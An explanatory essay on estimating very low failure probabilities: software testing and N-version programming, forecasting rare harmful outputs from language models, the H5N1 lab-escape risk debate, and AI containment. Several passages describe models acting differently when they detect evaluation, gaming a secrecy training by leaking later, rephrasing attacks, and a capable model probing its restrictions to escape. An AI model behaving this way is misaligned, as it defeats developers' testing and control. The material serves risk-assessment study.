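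Another way to estimate a program's failure rate is to extrapolate from its debugging record. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after five rounds of correction. If that trend continued and the program handled one input a minute, programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach one failure per billion hours. Finding the last of those bugs would take 42 years, even if the tests ran a thousand times faster than normal operation.

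Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot measure such low failure rates. Industry would have to weaken the requirement or give up on measuring whether software met it, and they found neither choice appealing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly judged, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that the requirements for critical software often exceed what engineers can achieve and, more often still, what they can demonstrate. They thought that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would help but not close the gap.

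A Bayesian calculation gives a similar answer. If an analyst starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A program that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of lasting ten more, and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another hundred. An analyst can reach a far more optimistic answer only by starting with strong grounds, from outside the test record, for believing that the program is very reliable.

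A program may well meet the limit even though its test record can't show that it does.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Redundancy seems to offer a way to establish failure rates that are too low to test directly. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the system follows the majority. If each of three versions has a failure probability p of one in a million per run, which testing can establish, and the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about 3p², or 3 in a trillion. Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe from the base rates of component events uses the same approach.

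Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. An earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities from the specification. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then simulated real use with a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

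Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. The average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where fewer than one would be expected. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

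Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. The common faults they had analysed all involved versions from both universities, which is evidence against the explanation that students at the same university had learned the same bad habits. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line and forgot the case where the angle between them is 180 degrees. Some of the versions that failed together had different faults, in unrelated parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), which Knight and Leveson wrote with Susan Brilliant, attributes this to inputs that are hard to handle correctly, which different programmers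 can get wrong in different ways.

Redundancy still helped when Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes, with the average failure rate falling from 700 per million inputs to 40. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 per million, so an analyst who measured every version accurately but assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40. Software has the same common-cause problem as the backup pumps, but the shared cause is the difficulty of the task, so versions can fail together without any physical connection.

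The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who advocated N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had followed a casual process, tested too little, and used classroom programmers and a very small program. They also said UCLA's experiments had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA experiments had never tested whether programs failed independently, and that UCLA's programs had failed more often than their own where UCLA had published failure rates. UCLA's latest specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to write different programs. A NASA study had since tested 20 versions from four universities, using methods close to UCLA's, and had also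 rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

The point about size is fair, since programs of about 550 lines can't show how large systems behave. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested. All these experiments also relied on students, though in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. But nobody in the dispute produced an experiment that tested for independence and found it.

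Butler and Finelli add that even a favourable experiment could not establish that versions of very reliable software fail independently. If a single version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate about 3 joint failures per 10 billion hours, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

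Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and that people have begun to experiment with the approach again. There is little reason to expect these versions to fail independently. Students at two universities who had never met made the same mistakes in their versions, and versions from one language model have even more in common.

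### What carries over to AI models

An AI product contains a lot of ordinary code, such as the software that runs the model, stores its conversations and restricts which tools it can use. That code has faults in the usual sense, and everything above applies to it. But the model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody has a complete specification to check it against. Someone testing a chatbot has to decide what counts as a failure, without a reference program like the one Knight and Leveson could use to check 241 results.

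*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. The comparison between models changes when the definition of failure expands to include gibberish or any answer that isn't a refusal.

Developers also replace models quickly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. Strictly, the trial count used in the rule of three restarts at zero with each new model, because tests of one model are not trials of the next.

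Testers may also miss whole kinds of failure, as Rasmussen's team missed fires. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for setting an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure testers haven't seen. The idea comes from ecology, where a biologist who keeps finding new species infers that many remain. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough.

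They tried the method on real sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering program had identified 538 kinds of failure. They needed about 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. If no failures had occurred, the rule of three would have required only 30 sessions for the same bound. The method also requires knowing the mix of tasks in real use, and it treats all new failures alike, whether the agent leaves a typing error or deletes a database. It can therefore bound the chance of missing routes, but the bound is far too high to rule out a rare catastrophic one.

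### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A chatbot that handles billions of queries can fail in ways too rare for any test set to reveal. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in real use would include about a hundred such cases. If the test found no failures, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 30,000 failures in those ten billion prompts.

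In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to improve on pass/fail testing by measuring near misses. A language model's answers vary at random, so a query that it refuses once might still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this probability, p, the query's elicitation probability. Even if the model refuses every test query, some of those queries will have been more likely than others to produce a harmful answer.

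The forecast extrapolates from the queries that came closest to failure. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should often follow a straight line among the highest scores. They fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

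For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest score is −2.6 and the highest is −2.2, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 8,300. About 1 query in 100 reaches the lower score and 1 in 1,000 reaches the higher, so the top score rises by 0.4 for each tenfold increase in queries. Extending this trend to 100,000 queries gives a top score of −1.4, which means the worst query would produce the harmful answer about 1 time in 58, compared with 1 in 8,300 for the worst query in the test.

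Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions that tested whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown.

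These results depend on favourable conditions. Another AI model, given the same instructions each time, generated both the test queries and the later queries, and nobody adapted them to the tested model's weaknesses. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes much more computation. They extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion in use would require a factor of a million.

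Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real users' chatbot messages that a filter had marked as toxic. They asked how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst case was too low in all eleven models. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 and got a figure about 60 times too low.

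They trace such errors to two assumptions, that the scores follow a straight line as far as the forecast extends it and that the sample includes any rare kind of prompt that is far more dangerous than the rest. Either may be false, and fitting the line better can't correct for a kind of prompt that isn't in the sample. Real prompts are more varied than the ones Jones and colleagues generated, so I would give more weight to the failures on real prompts than to the earlier successes.

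Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that its worst cases fall on the line. In an artificial game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of about 3. They warn that a model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

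Measuring the elicitation probabilities is becoming easier. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes a copy of the model less safe, collects harmful answers from the copy, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, and can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The tests used small open models and single questions, and relied on an AI judge that can make mistakes.

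Their results also show how sensitive the rates are to wording. For one model, rephrasing a hostile question without changing its meaning raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A base rate for a request therefore depends on how people phrase it, and people who want a harmful answer will try several phrasings.

All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. A language model may detect signs that it is being evaluated and act differently, which a mechanical component such as a valve can't do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* examines whether models classify simulations based on real conversations as evaluations less often than they do handwritten tests. The simulations exclude conversations with file attachments and users who don't share their data, so they too cover only part of real use.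 If a model misbehaves only when it classifies a conversation as real use, a million tests without misbehaviour put an upper limit of 3 in a million on the rate of misbehaviour in tests but don't limit the rate in use.

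## Laboratory accidents and the estimated risk of an escaped pandemic virus

In 2014 and 2015, the two sides of a debate in the microbiology journal *mBio* used the same American accident reports to estimate the risk of an escaped pandemic virus, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. They disagreed this much even though an escaped virus ought to be one of the easier rare disasters to estimate. Officials keep records of the accidents in which laboratory workers catch the diseases they study, and a virus, unlike a language model, does not behave differently when someone tests it.

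The argument was about experiments on H5N1 bird flu, which has killed around 60% of people with confirmed infections but does not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and a few other researchers had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use to study human influenza. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. In late 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that would make influenza and two coronaviruses more contagious or deadly, often called gain-of-function research, while it assessed the risks.

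### Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the public health researchers Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause and made a rough calculation based on two events, a worker catching the virus and the infection then spreading around the world.

For the first link they used reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates. Between 2004 and 2010 an average of 292 registered laboratories operated each year, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years. Four workers caught infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four levels of containment. For the second link, one simulation gave a 10 to 20% chance that a single infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak, and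 simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. So:

4 ÷ 2,044 ≈ 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year

0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year

At that rate, one laboratory would start a pandemic about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years of work.

The count of infections covers only BSL-3 laboratories, but the 2,044 years also include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, because the CDC had not published separate figures. The true BSL-3 rate is therefore higher than 0.2%. Lipsitch and Inglesby also listed reasons why their result might be too high. For example, most of the disputed experiments take place in laboratories with stricter rules than ordinary BSL-3, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people.

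The choice of exposure measure matters even more. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work in its BSL-3 laboratories between 1982 and 2003, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years. In the CDC reports, about 10,000 people a year had access to select agents, so four infections in seven years is one per 17,500 person-years. The two rates differ by a factor of about 165. The institute's record is older, and it counts hours worked in a BSL-3 laboratory, whereas the CDC reports count everyone with permission to use the agents, however rarely they did.

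Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated the number of deaths. Their article mistakenly puts the low end at 2 million, but its own inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, of whom 1% die) give about 17 million. *mBio* later published an erratum to the article. The two probabilities above don't depend on the death toll.

The second link has no base rate, because there is no set of past cases in which laboratory workers caught a new, contagious influenza virus. The 5 to 60% comes from models of how such a virus would spread. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. These escapes are precursors, since none of the outbreaks became a pandemic. The top event itself may have happened once, in 1977. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) counts that year's influenza pandemic among outbreaks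 that began in laboratories. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977, and that researchers then worked with little containment and tested live strains on people. Even if Klotz and Sylvester are right, a case from that period is weak evidence about the risk from a modern BSL-3 laboratory.

### Fouchier's chain of safeguards

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier objected that a general accident rate does not account for what a particular laboratory does to prevent accidents. In an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, people work at open-fronted cabinets and rely on the airflow to protect them. In his Rotterdam laboratory, the virus stays inside airtight boxes held below atmospheric pressure, and workers reach in through gloves fixed to the front. They work in pairs when handling animals. They have been vaccinated against H5N1, take antiviral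 drugs after any incident, and go into quarantine if they may have been exposed. Alarms keep people out when equipment fails, and Dutch and American inspectors visit.

Fouchier turned these precautions into numbers. None of the infections in the CDC reports involved a virus, so the calculation starts from fewer than one infection in 70,000 person-years and reduces that rate three times:

- Fewer than 1 infection in 70,000 person-years: below 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per person-year
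- Multiplied by 0.1 for better equipment, training and working in pairs: 1.4 × 10⁻⁶
- Multiplied by 0.35 because influenza vaccines prevent about 65% of infections: 5 × 10⁻⁷
- Multiplied by 0.2 because prompt antiviral treatment prevents about 80%: 1 × 10⁻⁷

Fouchier began with the same 5 to 60% chance of onward spread as Lipsitch and Inglesby. He assumed that vaccinating and treating workers would divide this risk by 100 because they would give off less virus. He divided it by another 100 because quarantine would reduce a worker's contacts from about 100 people in five days to one or none, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well among people. The chance of spread after an infection falls to between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵.

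Multiplying the estimates for the two links gives a risk of at most 3 × 10⁻¹² per person-year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so an infection that spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible, since the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

Fouchier gives a rate per person, while Lipsitch and Inglesby give one per laboratory. For a laboratory with ten workers, Fouchier's range becomes 2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, compared with roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for Lipsitch and Inglesby. Both estimates use the same 5 to 60% multiplier, so Lipsitch and Inglesby's is about 40 million times higher at either end of the range.

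The table splits that ratio into its parts. Because the factors multiply, the last column measures each share in powers of ten.

| Difference between the two calculations | Lowers the estimate by a factor of | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counting infections with viruses only (fewer than 1 instead of 4) | 4 | 8% |
| Ten workers in the laboratory, instead of the CDC average of 34 | 3.4 | 7% |
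| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | 13% |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | 6% |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | 9% |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | 26% |
| Quarantine | 100 | 26% |
| Ferret-adapted virus spreads less well in people | 2 | 4% |

Three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000, and all the other differences together account for a factor of about 390. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how well a few safeguards work, and little of it comes from the accident reports, which both sides shared.

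Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed all three of Fouchier's factors. They called the factor of 10 for better equipment and training arbitrary, and said that no data supported the factor of 100 for quarantine. Fouchier did cite studies for the other factor of 100, for workers giving off less virus, but Lipsitch and Inglesby read the clinical evidence as supporting a factor of 5 to 8.

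They also objected to the starting rate. Fouchier had removed bacterial infections from the count but kept the years of work on bacteria in the exposure. By the rule of three, a count of zero would put the upper limit at three times the figure Fouchier used. Outside the American reports, laboratory workers had caught viruses at BSL-3 or BSL-4 in several countries, including China, Singapore and Russia.

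Their third complaint was that Fouchier had counted vaccination twice. Many workers in the CDC reports were vaccinated against the pathogens they handled and were treated promptly after an exposure, so the 0.2% already includes much of that protection. The complaint is fair, but its effect is fairly small. Vaccination and drugs lower Fouchier's infection rate by a factor of 14, so removing both would still leave a gap of nearly 3 million.

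If an analyst accepts the criticisms of the large factors but keeps the rest of Fouchier's chain, the upper figure becomes about one pandemic in 900,000 years. This calculation drops the factor of 10 and the quarantine factor, uses 8 instead of 100 for virus given off, and applies the rule of three to the starting rate. The result is still about a thousand times less frequent than Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure, but about 37,000 times more frequent than Fouchier's once in 33 billion years, using the same accident data.

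Fouchier was right that precautions should count, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should give some credit for them. But measuring a safeguard's effect requires infection rates from laboratories with and without it, and Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for individual measures. The laboratory's own clean record could not supply those figures. Fouchier reported a decade of such transmission studies without an infection, and later wrote that just over a handful of laboratories had done this work. If six laboratories had each worked for ten years without an infection, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the infection rate at 5% per laboratory-year, so the true rate could be 0.2% or one in a million.

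The US Department of Homeland Security had already made a similar adjustment when it assessed a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas, according to Klotz and Sylvester. Its first assessment implied a chance of about 70% that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years. The department revised the figure to 0.11%, about 640 times lower. A National Research Council committee rejected the revision because it relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates" and mishandled how failures depend on each other.

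### Accidents outside the prepared laboratory

Lipsitch and Inglesby's most important criticism is about which accidents Fouchier's chain covers, not the size of any factor. Every safeguard in the chain protects people who work in the Rotterdam laboratory, but dangerous material sometimes leaves the laboratory equipped to handle it.

Three incidents at the CDC in 2014 followed this pattern. In two of them, staff sent anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus out of high containment because they wrongly believed the samples were no longer infectious. In the third, they sent out an influenza sample without knowing it was contaminated with a highly pathogenic bird flu. The recipients had no reason to take special precautions, and airtight boxes, vaccinated staff and a quarantine policy at the source would not have helped them.

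Mislabelled virus that infects someone elsewhere is a second route to a pandemic, so its probability adds to the total. If the chance of such an infection were 1 in a million per laboratory-year, and the chance that it then spread were 5%, this route alone would have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, more than 1,600 times Fouchier's upper figure for the whole risk. The 1 in a million is invented, but the second route would still dominate if the true figure were far lower. When the estimate for one route is as low as 3 × 10⁻¹¹, almost any route left out of the calculation is more probable.

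Drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure, so a missed exposure is a common-cause failure that disables both. In 2013, Merler and colleagues simulated an escape in the Netherlands and found a 5 to 15% chance that nobody would detect it. If 5% of infections go unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 20, however well they work in the other 95%. Fouchier credited quarantine alone with a factor of 100. He replied that electronic monitoring and visual checks make an unnoticed exposure unlikely. That is plausible for a torn glove, but Lipsitch and Inglesby quoted a review of laboratory infections in which most had no identifiable cause.

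In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (April 2015), Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis. He also accepted that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu viruses in these studies, and that biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out. But he did not see why the CDC incidents mattered, since nobody had been infected. The incidents don't change the count of infections, but they matter as precursors because they followed a route that the calculation leaves out.

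### Many laboratories over many years

The *mBio* figures so far describe one laboratory in one year. Klotz, in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, extended them to a whole field of research. If p is the chance that one laboratory causes an infection in the community in one year, then the chance of at least one such infection from n laboratories over y years has the same form as the chance of a software failure over many inputs:

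E = 1 − (1 − p)^(yn)

Klotz compared three values of p over ten years:

| Chance per laboratory-year (p) | Basis | 1 laboratory | 30 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | CDC reports | 2% | 45% |
| 2 in 10,000 | Klotz's guess for a laboratory with strict precautions | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | Fouchier's estimate | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz got 30 by doubling the number of laboratories affected by the funding pause. Fouchier objected that the real number was just over a handful, and that all of them took rigorous precautions. Using six laboratories instead of 30 would reduce the 45% to 11%, so the number of laboratories matters, but much less than the choice of p.

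The formula uses the same p for every laboratory. If 29 of the 30 were as safe as Fouchier claimed and one had the average CDC rate, the chance of an infection in the community over ten years would be 2% instead of 0.03%. Nearly all of the risk would come from that one laboratory, so an accurate estimate for the safest laboratory would be a poor guide to the risk from the whole field.

Klotz then tried to show that even Fouchier's infection rate was unacceptably high. Klotz multiplied 0.03% by a 10% chance of a pandemic and by 140 million deaths to get 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier complained that Klotz had given no reason for using 10%, when Fouchier had argued for about 1 in 100,000. Using the highest probability of spread in Fouchier's range would give about 0.004 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Even if the two sides had agreed on the infection rate, which is the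 component linked to accident records, their results could still have differed by a factor of more than 3,000.

### The official assessment and newer figures

The National Institutes of Health commissioned a full assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which delivered a draft at the end of 2015. The firm looked for infections in about 100 laboratories that had worked for 20 years, mostly on seasonal influenza, and found none. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, reports that the firm then assumed three infections had gone unnoticed, and calculated that the 100 laboratories together could set off a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

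Klotz calls the figure of three infections an educated guess. By coincidence, it matches the upper limit from the rule of three, which is 3 in 2,000, or 0.15% per laboratory-year, close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2%. Gryphon's analysts differed from Lipsitch and Inglesby mainly on the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic. They estimated that about 2% of infections with seasonal influenza would cause a local outbreak and about 20% of those outbreaks would become a pandemic. That gives a chance of 0.4% per infection, compared with Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5 to 60%. Part of the difference arises because many people have some immunity to seasonal strains but none to a new one.

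Gryphon's analysts also estimated how much stricter containment helps. Klotz used their figures to estimate the risk from contagious bird flu, assuming the precautions of a SARS laboratory, where infections would be about 3% as frequent as in a seasonal influenza laboratory. He got one pandemic in 5.6 million laboratory-years, which is about 540 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure and 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's highest. Klotz thought this was too low, because an infected worker can start a pandemic directly, and suggested that removing the step for a local outbreak would raise it fiftyfold. That correction is right only if Gryphon's two steps describe the same event. If the second step is whether public health staff can contain an outbreak that has already begun, both steps belong in the calculation.

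Casagrande, who led Gryphon's project, explained in the presentation *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016) that most laboratory accidents begin with human error, such as spills, cuts and misused centrifuges. But the team found almost no data on how often people in biology laboratories make such errors, apart from some on animal bites, and had to borrow rates from other industries. Casagrande said this ruled out a rigorous estimate of absolute risk.

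Comparisons between viruses held up better than absolute estimates, because an unknown error rate cancels out if people spill samples equally often whichever virus they use. For example, an altered seasonal strain that is two to three times as likely to escape local control, and would kill ten times as many people, carries 20 to 30 times the risk. Lewis and colleagues had likewise trusted the reactor study's method more for rankings than for absolute figures. Casagrande added that officials cannot use a ratio to decide whether to allow an experiment unless they have also decided how much risk is acceptable.

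Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used the absolute numbers anyway. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, they take from Gryphon's report a 0.002 to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of American research causes a pandemic. They double it to include deliberate misuse and multiply by four to include the rest of the world, which gives 0.016 to 0.8% per year. They then multiply by 1 in 10,000, a figure they describe as somewhat arbitrary, for the chance that a pandemic leads to an existential catastrophe. The result is 1.6 to 80 in 100 million per year. The factor of 50 between the low and high ends comes entirely from Gryphon's range. The step from pandemic to existential catastrophe has no precedent, but they entered a single number for it, so the final range is narrower than their knowledge justifies.

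More recent accident data give nearly the same infection rate. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by Klotz of 0.003 per laboratory-year, based on releases from high-containment laboratories between 2003 and 2017. But the number of laboratories has grown. By 2023, 51 BSL-4 laboratories were operating and 18 more were planned or under construction. There are also thousands of BSL-3 laboratories.

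Cohen and colleagues also modelled the effect of a safeguard, which was missing from the 2015 argument. They simulated a community of 1,000 people, including 20 laboratory workers, one of whom had caught a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine tests, 42% of simulations led to an outbreak of at least 50 cases. Testing the workers five times a week with a fairly sensitive test, and isolating them a day after a positive result, reduced this to 12%.

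That is a factor of 3.5, compared with Fouchier's factor of 100 for quarantine. The comparison is not exact, because the virus is different and Fouchier planned to isolate people straight after a known exposure. But a virus can spread before anyone has symptoms or a positive test, and the simulation suggests how much protection even an attentive laboratory loses as a result.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

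Lipsitch and Inglesby ended their reply with an argument that applies to any very small estimate. It comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A report estimates only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe. The total is then about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

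Ord and colleagues look for evidence of how often such mistakes happen. One statistical study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1 to 2% of drug doses in hospitals involve a dosing error, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Even with correct arithmetic, a calculation can fail because its model leaves something out or because the theory behind it is wrong. Published estimates of pandemic risk can contain such errors too, as with the figure of 2 million deaths that should have been 17 million.

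In Fouchier's calculation, P(X given A) is at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per laboratory-year. If the adjustments for local safeguards are wrong, a natural fallback is the general rate, for which Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure was about 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year. If the adjustments have a 99.9% chance of being sound, which is generous, the second term is 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, more than 3,000 times the calculated risk. Even if the fallback rate is a thousand times too high, the second term is 1 in 10 billion, about three times Fouchier's figure.

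A flawed calculation could also have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but an estimate already close to zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high. Allowing for the same chance of error barely changes a larger estimate. If there were a 10% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby were completely wrong and the true risk was zero, their estimate of 0.1% would fall only to 0.09%.

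The argument has a weakness, because P(X given not A) is usually a guess, and a critic who can choose any value can make any small risk look large. Here the accident record limits the choice, at least for the infection link. Ord and colleagues also reject the idea that such doubt makes all small estimates useless. Adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong, but multiplying in another safeguard at the same laboratory does not, because that still assumes the accident happens there.

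### Containing an AI system

AI developers face a similar task when they run a model on isolated computers and restrict the tools and networks it can reach. Using 0.2% per year as the chance that a model gets out would be a mistake, because that figure describes people accidentally catching infections from the pathogens they work with. Unlike a virus, a capable model might look for weaknesses in its restrictions, and a more capable successor might find some that the first one missed. The escape rate would then depend on the model as well as on the precautions.

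The unit of exposure doesn't carry over to AI either. Virologists count laboratory-years, but a developer may run a model millions of times in a year. If each run has a 1 in a million chance of escape, Klotz's formula gives a 63% chance of at least one escape in a million runs. Copies of one model running behind the same faulty restriction would not fail independently, so there would probably be fewer separate incidents than the formula predicts, and more copies would escape in each.

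The record of human error does carry over to AI. Laboratory workers have a strong personal reason to be careful, decades of written procedures and regular inspections, yet they still caught infections about once in 500 laboratory-years by the lowest count. CDC staff sent out live pathogens because they believed the samples were harmless. People who run AI systems can make similar mistakes, such as unknowingly connecting an isolated computer to the internet. This doesn't set a minimum escape rate for AI, since software restrictions may be easier to check than a worker's technique. But a developer who claims a risk of one in a million per year implies that it is about 2,000 times more reliable than BSL-3 laboratories, and would need evidence about its own staff and equipment to support that.

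The step after the escape is harder to estimate. Epidemiologists know how influenza passes from person to person and have several past pandemics to compare with their models, yet their estimates of the probability that one infection would spread ranged from 5 to 60% before any adjustment for safeguards. Nobody has comparable measurements of what an escaped AI system would do, how quickly it could copy itself, or how often people would manage to shut it down.

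Casagrande's method can compare two risks without a known base rate, but only if the unknown rate is the same in both cases and so cancels. That is probably true of laboratory spills, because people are likely to spill samples equally often whichever strain is in the tube. It may not be true of escape attempts by an AI model. A developer could test two sets of restrictions and report that one stops ten times as many attempts, without knowing how often a model would try. However, a model that meets the stronger restrictions may try more often, or try something else.

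## Security breaches and quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Nobody has counted how often AI models try to escape, but police forces, government agencies and security firms have counted cyberattacks for years. Cyberattackers also look for weaknesses and change their methods when one fails. If decomposition works for any harm involving AI, it should work for cyberattacks. The fullest attempt so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI. It presents nine models of cyberattack and estimates how much AI adds to the damage from each.

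### Four factors and six steps

All nine models use the same formula:

Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that all steps succeed × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were rare, unrealistic or unlikely to benefit from AI. The nine that remain range from an amateur who diverts company invoices to a state agency that steals missile designs. The others cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that knock websites offline, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity companies.

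Next they split each scenario into the four factors. To estimate the chance of success, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving data out of it. They kept an objective only if failing at it would end the attack. An attack therefore succeeds only if it achieves all the remaining objectives (an AND gate). By the chain rule, its chance of success is the product of the chances of achieving each objective, given that the earlier ones were achieved.

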